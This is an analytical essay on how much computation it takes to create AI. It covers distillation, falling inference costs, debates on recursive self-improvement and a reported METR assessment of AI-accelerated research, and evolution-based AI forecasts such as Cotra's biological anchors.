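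How much to add for the text depends on what we count. We could count the thought that went into writing it. At one token a second, about an average typist's speed, 10^13 tokens take 10^13 seconds to write. At 10^15 FLOP/s per writer, that comes to 10^28 FLOP, or perhaps ten times as much with pauses to think. We could instead count the whole of culture as thirty years of brain activity for each of the roughly 10^11 people ever born, though this overstates the total because many of them died young. A still broader estimate could include evolution.

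| What the account includes | FLOP | Thirty-year runs of one copy |
|---|---|---|
| The training run | 6 × 10^24 | 300 |
| Writing the training text | 10^28 | 500,000 |
| The brain activity of everyone ever born | 10^35 | 5 × 10^12 |
| The evolution of nervous systems | 10^41 | 5 × 10^18 |

Counting the writing of the training text as part of creating a model also changes how creation compares with use. If a billion people each ran 1,000 tokens a day through the model, they would take about 137 years to use 10^28 FLOP. But many models learn from much the same text. If a hundred models split that total equally, use would match each one's share in about 16 months.

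How much computation to count toward a language model depends on the question. If the question is how much computation it took for intelligence to arise at all, we should count everything, including evolution and culture. By that count, designing a language model took 10^41 FLOP, but so did designing every other human product, such as a thermostat. A person's abilities also depend on evolution and culture, so it would be inconsistent to count them for the model but not for the person.

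An estimate of the resources engineers still need should leave these amounts out. The writers wrote for their own reasons, and their text would exist if nobody had ever trained a model on it. Engineers have to collect and clean the text, and may have to pay for the right to use it, but they don't have to repeat the evolution that produced the writers. The argument that AI must wait until designers have evolution's resources is about what engineers will need in the future. In that context, the existing text is a reason to expect AI sooner, because it lets engineers start from evolution's results.

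### Learning from another model

The same accounting problem arises when one model learns from another. In distillation, engineers collect the outputs of an existing model and train a new model to reproduce them. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation.

If those exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens and the teacher was the size of the example model, producing them took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the computation used to train the teacher. The student benefits from the teacher's training without repeating it. Because the student's developers were partly copying the teacher, an account that left the teacher out would make it look as if they had found a way to create intelligence with far less computation.

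Distillation falls between designing a system and copying one. Copying a model's file reproduces it exactly and needs no training. A student model's developers have only the teacher's outputs, so they still need a network, a training run and usually a lot of other text. Training on human writing is similar, with people as the teachers. The best version of the objection therefore counts part of a language model's training as copying. If that is right, language models are poor evidence about what it would take to create a mind with no existing mind to learn from.

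A developer that borrows from others still has to do most of the work itself. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them, so following shortens the lag by about seven months. Following includes distillation, reading about methods that work, using similar training tasks and sometimes stealing secrets.

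Followers also continue to pay for experiments. MiniMax spent a larger share of its research computing on final runs than OpenAI did, as one might expect when others have already found out what works, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that these companies don't learn enough from others to avoid running experiments themselves.

A teacher's ability also does not set a firm limit on the student's. Models have found proofs that no human text contained. Reinforcement learning helps because the model learns from its own attempts, and a proof checker can score a proof that nobody has seen before.

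A system trained by self-play needs no teacher. AlphaZero used no human games, so the work of earlier chess players doesn't count toward the resources used to create it. Generating its training games took at most 1.5 × 10^22 operations, or 1.5% of a human lifetime's computation if that total is 10^24 FLOP. But self-play requires an exact test of success, which people have for games, mathematics and much of programming. Human examples are harder to replace in other fields.

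### The falling cost of a fixed ability

Design cost and running cost also change over time, even for the same level of ability. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that the cost fell by about 47 percent per quarter, or about 13-fold per year.

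One of the benchmarks has doctorate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75 percent of them correctly at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score at four hundredths of a cent a question.

The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to about fivefold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The rate also varies by subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year on games to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

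These figures are all prices, and a price can fall without any saving in computation. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that a company may accept a smaller profit or sell at a loss to attract customers. The benchmarks also leave out the work of checking an answer before anyone relies on it. Another reader expected the cost of finished, trustworthy work to fall much more slowly than these prices.

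Some of the saving must be in computation, though. By the second rule, answering a question takes 2N FLOP for each token the model reads or writes. The cost can therefore fall if a smaller model does as well, the model needs fewer tokens, or each FLOP gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a given score fell six times as fast as the price of computing, so cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall.

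If a later model takes the same computation to train but a tenth as much per answer, it can give ten times as many answers before running it has used more computation than training it. The ratio of the resources used for design to those used for running therefore rises, as it did when later programs played better chess than Deep Blue on much smaller machines.

Training a model to a given level of ability also takes less computation over time. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms, not just more computation. Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods available in 2026 need about a third of the computation to get the same result. If an earlier model, Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, he thinks a developer using the new methods could match it with 10^26.

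## AI systems that help build their successors

AI systems now help find ways to reduce training compute, so each generation helps design the next. If each generation can build a better one with no more resources than its own makers used, human designers' lack of resources matters only until the process starts. The process may soon stall if every step takes far more resources than the one before.

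### Good's argument and Chalmers's assumption

The statistician I. J. Good described a chain of machines designing their successors in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

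His definition guarantees that the machine is a better designer than we are, but not that its successors will keep improving by large amounts. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing assumption in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His proportionality thesis holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, if people can build an AI that is 10 percent more intelligent than themselves, that AI can build another that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and 25 such steps multiply intelligence by about eleven.

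Chalmers accepted that the thesis might fail. A 10 percent gain might lead to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The gains would never stop, but no machine would be more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the human designers.

### If difficulty grows as the square of intelligence

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014) that returns diminish much faster than that. In his central calculation, which Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Naam assumes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows as the square of its level. He concludes that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design only an AI 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

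This figure assumes that a team at level 1 can build only something at level 1, but the team in the example built an AI at level 2. That AI can handle twice as much difficulty as the team, so under a square law it can build something √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as what the team could build. If the team could build only at level 1, the next AI would be at level 1.41, which is worse than the first AI and about 70 percent of its level.

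The correction is simple. An AI at level 2 has difficulty 2² = 4, so a designer at level 1 can handle difficulty 4, and a designer at level L can handle 4L. The best AI it can build is therefore

next(L) = √(4L).

Starting from the team's first AI, the levels are 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on towards 4, where √(4 × 4) = 4 and progress stops. Each gain is smaller than the last, but no generation is worse than its makers. Gwern adds that an AI could always copy itself, so its successor never has to be less intelligent.

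In his follow-up post, Naam rightly assumes that a mind of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2, where intelligence means the ability to do AI research. One of his readers, Paul Baumbart, had calculated the results for several ways the difficulty of creating greater intelligence might grow, and Naam concluded that almost any difficulty that grows faster than intelligence prevents a runaway. The table gives the intelligence levels that follow from this assumption, so the first AI in every row is at level 2.

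| Difficulty of designing level N | Second AI | Third AI | Fourth AI | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 4 | 8 | 16 | None |
| N^1.1 | 3.76 | 6.66 | 11.2 | 2,048 |
| N^1.5 | 3.17 | 4.32 | 5.31 | 8 |
| N² | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 4 |
| N³ | 2.52 | 2.72 | 2.79 | 2.83 |
| e^N | 2.69 | 2.99 | 3.10 | 3.15 |

Naam is right that ability grows without limit only in the first row. But a limit of 2,048 times the original team's ability would do little to reassure people who worry about an intelligence explosion. Nobody has measured which row is closest to the truth.

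The limits also assume that every generation has the same computing power and time. With ten times the resources, the limit rises from 4 to 40 under the square law, but only from 3.15 to 6.1 if difficulty grows exponentially. Under the square law, an AI at level 2 needs twice the resources of the original project to build one at level 4, and an AI at level 4 needs four times the original resources to build one at level 8. So if Naam's assumption holds, each generation needs more resources than the last to improve by the same proportion. If computing power doubles with every generation, the levels double too.

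### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky called the disputed quantity the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much cognitive ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He thought human evolution was evidence that these returns are high. Natural selection did not get better at finding improvements while our ancestors' brains were growing, yet the brains kept improving, which would be surprising if each improvement had been much harder to find than the last. But this evidence only covers brains between an ape's and a human's, and the difficulty could rise more steeply above that range.

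Naam had supported the opposite view with examples such as the travelling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The work needed for an exact answer rises steeply with the number of cities. Gwern replies that people rarely need an exact answer to the hardest possible case. Programs have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 one had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible.

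Gwern also accepts that returns diminish, but denies that this makes the consequences small. A human brain has 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and each added neuron probably contributed less than those before it, yet humans, unlike cats, transformed the planet. An AI that runs into diminishing returns can also acquire more computers. This is a good reply to someone who thinks AI will never matter much, but Gwern concedes that continued improvement may take more and more resources.

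The philosopher David Thorstad expects those resources to run short. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas become harder to find and that a research process can go no faster than its slowest essential part. Computing hardware also faces physical limits. He adds that enormous increases in computing power have brought much smaller increases in what computers can do.

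One of Thorstad's examples comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. At one doubling every two years, density doubled about twenty times over the period they studied, so each doubling took roughly 16 percent more researchers than the one before. Human researchers did not become 16 percent more productive with each doubling, so companies had to hire more of them. AI systems doing the research might improve that fast, because they run on the chips. The outcome depends on whether they improve faster than the research gets harder, and Thorstad's point about computing power and ability is a reason to doubt that they will.

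### An outside assessment of Anthropic

In 2026, outsiders could examine an AI company's research in some detail for the first time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. METR published its findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

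METR tracked the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of abilities. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

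METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, it would be 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but could not explain why it lasted.

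Others attribute less of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. In a November 2026 post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam says he thinks much of it came from catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR itself warned that it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, or to reasons why Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow.

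METR's finding about training compute doesn't show how fast Anthropic would improve its models if its supply of computation stayed fixed, which is the case Naam's calculations describe. Companies were already increasing training compute rapidly before October 2025, so the old pace of progress includes the effect of that growth. AI labour may have doubled that pace while the supply of computation kept growing.

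Outsiders also cannot check the attribution to AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply from Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who disclosed the Claude models' training compute. He said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

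In November, OpenAI published a record of how its base models' perplexity has improved. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI asked other companies to publish the same figures and proposed using them to pace development. Outsiders could use such records to follow the pace of improvement, but they couldn't tell from a fall in perplexity whether people or AI systems found the better methods.

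### From faster researchers to faster progress

In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People often misjudge their own productivity, and even if the estimate were correct, progress might be only twice as fast.

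A note from July by METR (2026) shows how a large gain in one part of the work shrinks in the total. Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take half of their time, a standard economic model puts the increase in their total output at

8^0.5 = 2.83.

The exponent is coding's share of the work. METR assumed that the new code was as good as the old and no more verbose.

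The same formula can connect the other two figures. If researchers are 12 times as productive and progress is twice as fast, their work would have an exponent of about 0.28, because 12^0.28 is close to 2. The remaining 0.72 would be the exponent for whatever AI had not sped up, such as the computation for experiments. This is only an illustration, since METR doesn't attribute the whole acceleration to AI and the poll covered only some of the staff.

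### What AI agents can do without help

METR also tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. This length doubled about every four months on METR's original set of tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and some that were more open-ended, and found that progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential.

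*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that the tenfold yearly growth in computing used for reinforcement learning would slow in 2026 or 2027, once it took up a sizeable share of companies' total computing, because a large share can't grow much faster than the total. METR still found exponential growth in its November update, though that alone doesn't rule out a slower rate.

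The models did worse on tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its researchers found none of the results useful, as Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Agents also do worse in real research work than METR's benchmark suggests. *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update from OpenAI, estimates how often agents completed tasks for OpenAI's researchers on their own. The share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 percent of the time at launching them.

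Naam compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time, which he puts at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes inside Google. Forecasts extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people METR times are new to each task, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project. Naam notes that this was thought to account for a factor of up to ten, which leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

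Naam's evidence shows that AI does less of the research than benchmarks suggest, and he argues that it is also improving more slowly than they predict. But his evidence doesn't show that improvement has stopped, and OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

### The price of an improvement

METR compared human and AI designers directly by giving both the same job, the NanoGPT speedrun, and adding up what they spent. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the results. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, 82 recorded improvements have cut the training time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to under two.

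METR estimated that contributors needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1 percent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. Six AI models then started from an advanced record, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run for running the model and testing its ideas. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, while people would have gained about 4 percent for $10,000 at METR's rate. On small budgets, up to $3,300 for the best model, AI improved speed more cheaply than people did.

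Both models are now several releases old, so the balance has probably shifted. The test is still useful because it measures AI labour and experiments in the same unit. When AI does the research, its labour uses computing. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. A generation built with AI labour could therefore take more resources to design than the one before, even if its final training run were no bigger.

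### Which resource runs short

If AI labour becomes plentiful, progress depends on the other things research needs, such as computers for experiments. A large training run takes weeks however quickly its designers think. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. The researchers would evidently trade a lot of hardware for agents, but hardware is still scarce enough that the median researcher would not give up half of it.

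A shortage of ideas seems to be a weaker constraint than it was. The maintainer of the NanoGPT speedrun thought about 70 percent of the models' ideas were usable in principle, though many were not very original. Evaluation may be a harder constraint. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check success, and METR's results suggest that AI is still poor at devising tests for this. If people have to judge every promising direction, their time will limit how much cheap AI labour can achieve.

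METR saw no sign that computing, data or a lack of better algorithms would block further progress within twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment. It considers further acceleration a significant risk. According to Rodriguez, this would happen because a better model would do more of the research, so its successor would arrive sooner and do even more. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also sees no clear bottleneck.

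Thorstad's argument implies that the acceleration will fade as the remaining problems get harder and the slowest parts of research limit overall progress. Naam expects AI performance on messy real work to keep lagging behind benchmark results. The two sides would disagree most about a company that stopped buying computers. Someone who believes in high returns on cognitive reinvestment would expect its AI researchers to keep finding large improvements on the existing hardware, while Thorstad would expect each improvement to take longer than the last.

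## Forecasts that dated AI by evolution's computing budget

The supply of computing has grown fairly steadily for decades, so forecasters have tried to predict when AI will arrive by estimating how much computation it needs and when a developer will have that much. Some based their estimate of the computation needed on how much evolution used to produce intelligence. Their conclusions depend on whether they treated that amount as a minimum or a maximum.

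### A minimum or a maximum

Cotra estimates that animal nervous systems performed 10^41 FLOP over the course of evolution. If that is a lower bound on what engineers need, human-level AI can't arrive before someone has that much computation. If it is an upper bound, AI could arrive much sooner, and should be possible at the latest once someone has that much computation, provided someone pays for the search.

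Evolution's success is evidence only for an upper bound on the resources needed to create intelligence. The argument that AI must wait for evolution's resources requires a lower bound. Someone who finds a lost key after six hours has shown that six hours of searching can be enough, but another person might find it in a minute by remembering where they last used it.

People have mistaken the upper bound for a lower one. Yudkowsky recalled that around 2006 someone online added up the computation of all the brains that came before modern humans, got more than 10^40 operations, and concluded that AI wasn't coming any time soon.

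There is also some evidence against the lower bound. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation. People can use theory, planning and foresight instead of relying, as evolution does, on huge populations and many generations. Shulman therefore expects problems to be much easier for engineers than the evolutionary bound suggests, though the gap may vary by problem.

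### Moravec's and Chalmers's argument

Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec used evolution's success to argue that AI is near. Moravec compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Chalmers reasoned that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, so people can probably produce it too before long.

Shulman and Bostrom distinguished two arguments from evolution to AI. One, the argument from problem difficulty, is that if blind evolution could find intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. This argument doesn't predict when they will. It also assumes that engineers are good at finding new methods, which evolution's success can't establish. Someone optimistic enough about engineers wouldn't need evolution as evidence.

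The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that engineers will soon have computers fast enough to repeat evolution's search. In 2012, the date this implied was distant. The fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, performed 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century at that rate adds 15 orders of magnitude, reaching 10^31 FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom's range for a one-year rerun of evolution, once corrected, is 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s, which would take about 120 to 190 years to reach. They concluded that the argument depends on engineers making the search far more efficient, perhaps by up to thirty orders of magnitude.

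Other forecasters dated AI by the brain's own computing speed, which gave much earlier dates. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations per second, which was based on the retina. Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach that speed between 2004 and 2008, and said AI researchers might get access to such machines up to ten years later. Simulating every neuron separately would take 10^17 operations per second, a speed Bostrom expected between 2015 and 2024.

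The hardware arrived roughly on time. The K computer was a hundred times faster than Moravec's figure, and El Capitan is faster than either estimate. But people still didn't know how to design a mind when they had enough computation to run one. Bostrom knew that AI would also need software, and hoped that neuroscience would soon discover the brain's learning rules. The computation needed to run a brain is therefore not an upper bound on the computation needed to design a mind, whereas evolution's total at least includes a search that worked.

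### Every observer finds that evolution succeeded

Evolution's computing budget may be too low even as an upper bound, because evolution may have produced intelligence by luck. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and intelligence evolves on most planets that have life. In the other, workable designs are so rare that intelligence evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000.

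In either case, every civilisation that evolves will find that intelligence evolved on its planet. This is an observation selection effect. Shulman illustrates it with a contrast to sonar, which bats and dolphins evolved. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably not see it on Earth, so its existence is evidence that it isn't. We can't reason the same way about intelligence, because we would not be here if it had failed to evolve.

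The effect matters for the amount of computation as well as the odds. If intelligence evolves on one planet in N, engineers who repeat evolution's search can expect to simulate N planets, which would take N × 10^41 FLOP by Cotra's count. This makes little difference if N is 10, but if N is 10^1000, the upper bound is too high to be useful.

### Two rules for reasoning about luck

How much the selection effect weakens the upper bound depends on what people should infer from their own existence, a question philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom use a thought experiment to explain the two main answers.

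God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, here the people God created. Everyone is in the first ten rooms on heads, but only 1 percent of people are on tails. Finding yourself in one of those rooms is therefore 100 times as likely on heads, so the probability of heads is 100/101.

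The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers. Before you learn your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning the number exactly cancels this advantage, so heads and tails become equally likely.

The two rules disagree much more about evolution. If the group consists of evolved civilisations, the Self-Sampling Assumption gives no reason to prefer either of Shulman and Bostrom's possibilities, since under both, every civilisation finds that evolution succeeded. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, someone who initially thought the two equally likely should conclude that easy evolution is 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution, because it produces that many times more observers like us. Biological evidence that favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to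 one would only reduce that ratio to 10^976.

The boost has a limit. We evolved late in our planet's life and see no aliens, so a universe where intelligence arises very quickly and everywhere might contain fewer observers in our position. Shulman and Bostrom find that, under the Self-Indication Assumption, the chance of intelligence evolving in a given solar system could still be some orders of magnitude below one, but nowhere near as low as one in 10^1000.

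A supporter of this rule can therefore keep evolution's budget as an upper bound with only a modest correction. But the rule leads to almost the same conclusion whatever biologists discover. It also implies that anyone who assigns any probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should be certain of living in one. People who find that unacceptable need evidence from Earth's history instead.

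### Clever animals and hard steps

Other intelligent animals provide one kind of evidence about how much luck it took to evolve intelligence, because our existence guarantees only that it evolved in our own line of descent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses had only a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately. Crows and elephants, whose lines split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago respectively, also became intelligent independently. Going from a simple nervous system to a crow's abilities therefore probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

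Shulman thinks this leaves three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. There may be a hard step between crows and humans. Or the common ancestor may, by great luck, have had a kind of brain that evolution could easily extend.

The timing of evolution also limits how many lucky steps there were. The economist Robin Hanson, building on work by the physicist Brandon Carter, imagined people who each have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Almost everyone fails, and we hear only about those who succeed. They spend about the same time on each of the three hardest locks, because anyone who needed ten hours for one would have failed. The time they have left at the end is also about as long as they spent on each hard lock.

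Earth's habitable period works like the hour. Suppose intelligence requires n steps in order, each of which would normally take longer than the whole period. Among planets that finish in time, the fraction that finish within the first part *f* of the period is

fraction = *f*^n.

Humans appeared about 80 percent of the way through Earth's habitable period, with roughly 1.1 billion years left. If evolving intelligence took seven hard steps, the chance of our appearing this early would be 0.8^7, or 21 percent, so our timing would be somewhat early but not remarkable. With a hundred steps, the chance would be about two in ten billion. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there were probably few hard steps, and at most one in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

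Limiting the number of hard steps doesn't limit how hard each one was. The chance that a planet completes all n hard steps in time is roughly 1/n! multiplied, for each step, by the habitable period divided by the step's average time. For three steps that would each take ten habitable periods on average, this is 1/6 × 1/1,000, or one chance in 6,000. Multiplying Cotra's total by 6,000 raises it to 6 × 10^44 FLOP. If each step would take a million periods, the total is 6 × 10^59 FLOP, and we can't tell from the timing evidence which case is correct.

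However, many of the hard steps may not matter to engineers. The origin of life and of complex cells may have taken enormous luck, but a computer needs neither. Only luck after the first nervous systems evolved raises the upper bound, and the clever animals are evidence that evolution didn't need much luck after that point.

AI research now also provides evidence about how rare workable designs for intelligence are. If only one design in 10^1000 worked, it is very unlikely that engineers would have built programs that write software and prove theorems. But language models learned from human text, so they are weaker evidence about how easily intelligence arises without an existing example.

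### Cotra's forecast

Cotra's 2020 report used evolution's budget more carefully, as one of several guesses about how much computation AI might need. Many people who worried about AI read it. *Biological Anchors*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that Open Philanthropy, which asked for the report, probably controlled most of the money in AI safety.

The report forecast when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra compared the computation needed to train such a model to several biological quantities, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists the typical total for each anchor and the weight she gave it.

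| Anchor | What the training compute corresponds to | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, with adjustments | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network with feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
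| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after weeks or years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covered the possibility that all of these were far too low. The horizon is roughly how much experience a model needs before it is clear whether a change helped or hurt. Predicting the next word has a short horizon, while running a company has a long one. Cotra called the horizon the largest source of uncertainty.

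Cotra adjusted the lifetime anchor to well above the 10^24 FLOP of a thirty-year lifetime because human inventions are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. A low figure would also have implied that some AI projects before 2020 had a good chance of being transformative, but none were.

She then estimated how fast the affordable amount of computation would grow. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's output.

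Together these assumptions gave about an 8 percent chance that a transformative model would be affordable before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that her estimate for 2036 was 18 percent, but ranged from 2 percent on her most conservative assumptions to 45 percent on her most aggressive.

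*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* estimates that, on the evolution anchor alone, the chance of AGI doesn't reach 50 percent until about 2090 and then levels off. This is because the paper limits how much each source of growth can add to the computation available. Cheaper computing could add at most six orders of magnitude and better algorithms at most five. Spending could add about six by 2090, starting from a million dollars in 2020. Adding these 17 orders of magnitude to GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP gives 3 × 10^40, just short of evolution's total.

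Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her dates earlier, giving a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. One reason was that AI had progressed surprisingly fast. She also counted less capable AI as transformative, because an AI that automated most AI research could quickly lead to one that did everything else. And she thought that training with short horizons might be enough. None of these reasons involved a new estimate of evolution's computation.

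### Yudkowsky's criticism and the replies

In 2021 Yudkowsky argued that nobody can use biological quantities to predict when AI will arrive, even with careful estimates. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody expects AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. This comparison is obviously absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. They also use computation very differently, but we know less about that, so predicting AI's arrival from the brain's computation sounds more reasonable than it is.

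In his view, the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation AI takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate only the first of these. Knowledge rarely disappears, so the computation needed should keep falling. Forecasters could therefore have predicted that evolution's total was too high, even before anyone knew what would replace blind search.

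He offered another way to think about it for people who insisted on biological comparisons. A programmer in 1960 with an unlimited computer might have had no better plan than to run a giant evolutionary tournament. By Cotra's own figures, modern training methods take many orders of magnitude less computation. As knowledge grows, the computation needed falls from the amount evolution used towards the amount a single brain uses, and perhaps below it.

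Yudkowsky also noticed that Cotra's median forecast was thirty years away. Decades earlier, the writer Charles Platt had joked that forecasts of AI always put it thirty years away. Yudkowsky suspected that flexible assumptions had led Cotra to a date that sounded sensible.

Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the report. It estimated when one very expensive method would become affordable, without assuming that developers would still use the methods of 2020. By that date, someone would probably have used either that method or a cheaper one. The date was therefore a "soft upper bound", though Cotra treated it as a central estimate because other obstacles, such as regulation or missing data, could cause delays. Karnofsky also thought that past forecasts of "a few decades" had been quite good compared with the common view that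 AI was very far off.

Yudkowsky partly accepted a related point, that Cotra's date is an upper bound only if her method would work. He had been arguing both that the method might not work at all and that better methods could only bring AI sooner. He settled on saying that the calculation showed very little about when AI would arrive, and that he had separate reasons for thinking the dates were too late.

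Neither Cotra nor Yudkowsky thought that developers would have to match evolution's computation before they could build AI, so neither supported the lower bound that the resource argument requires. Cotra gave a 10 percent weight to needing about that much computation, and Yudkowsky thought the figure ridiculously high.

### Closing fourteen orders of magnitude

For someone who does accept evolution's budget as the target, the remaining wait is easy to calculate. If the largest training run takes 10^27 FLOP, as Greenblatt speculated for Claude Mythos, the gap to 10^41 is 14 orders of magnitude. At Shulman and Bostrom's rate of one order every 6.7 years, closing it takes

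14 × 6.7 ≈ 94 years.

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, each year adds log10(4.5) ≈ 0.65 orders, so the wait is

14 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 21 years.

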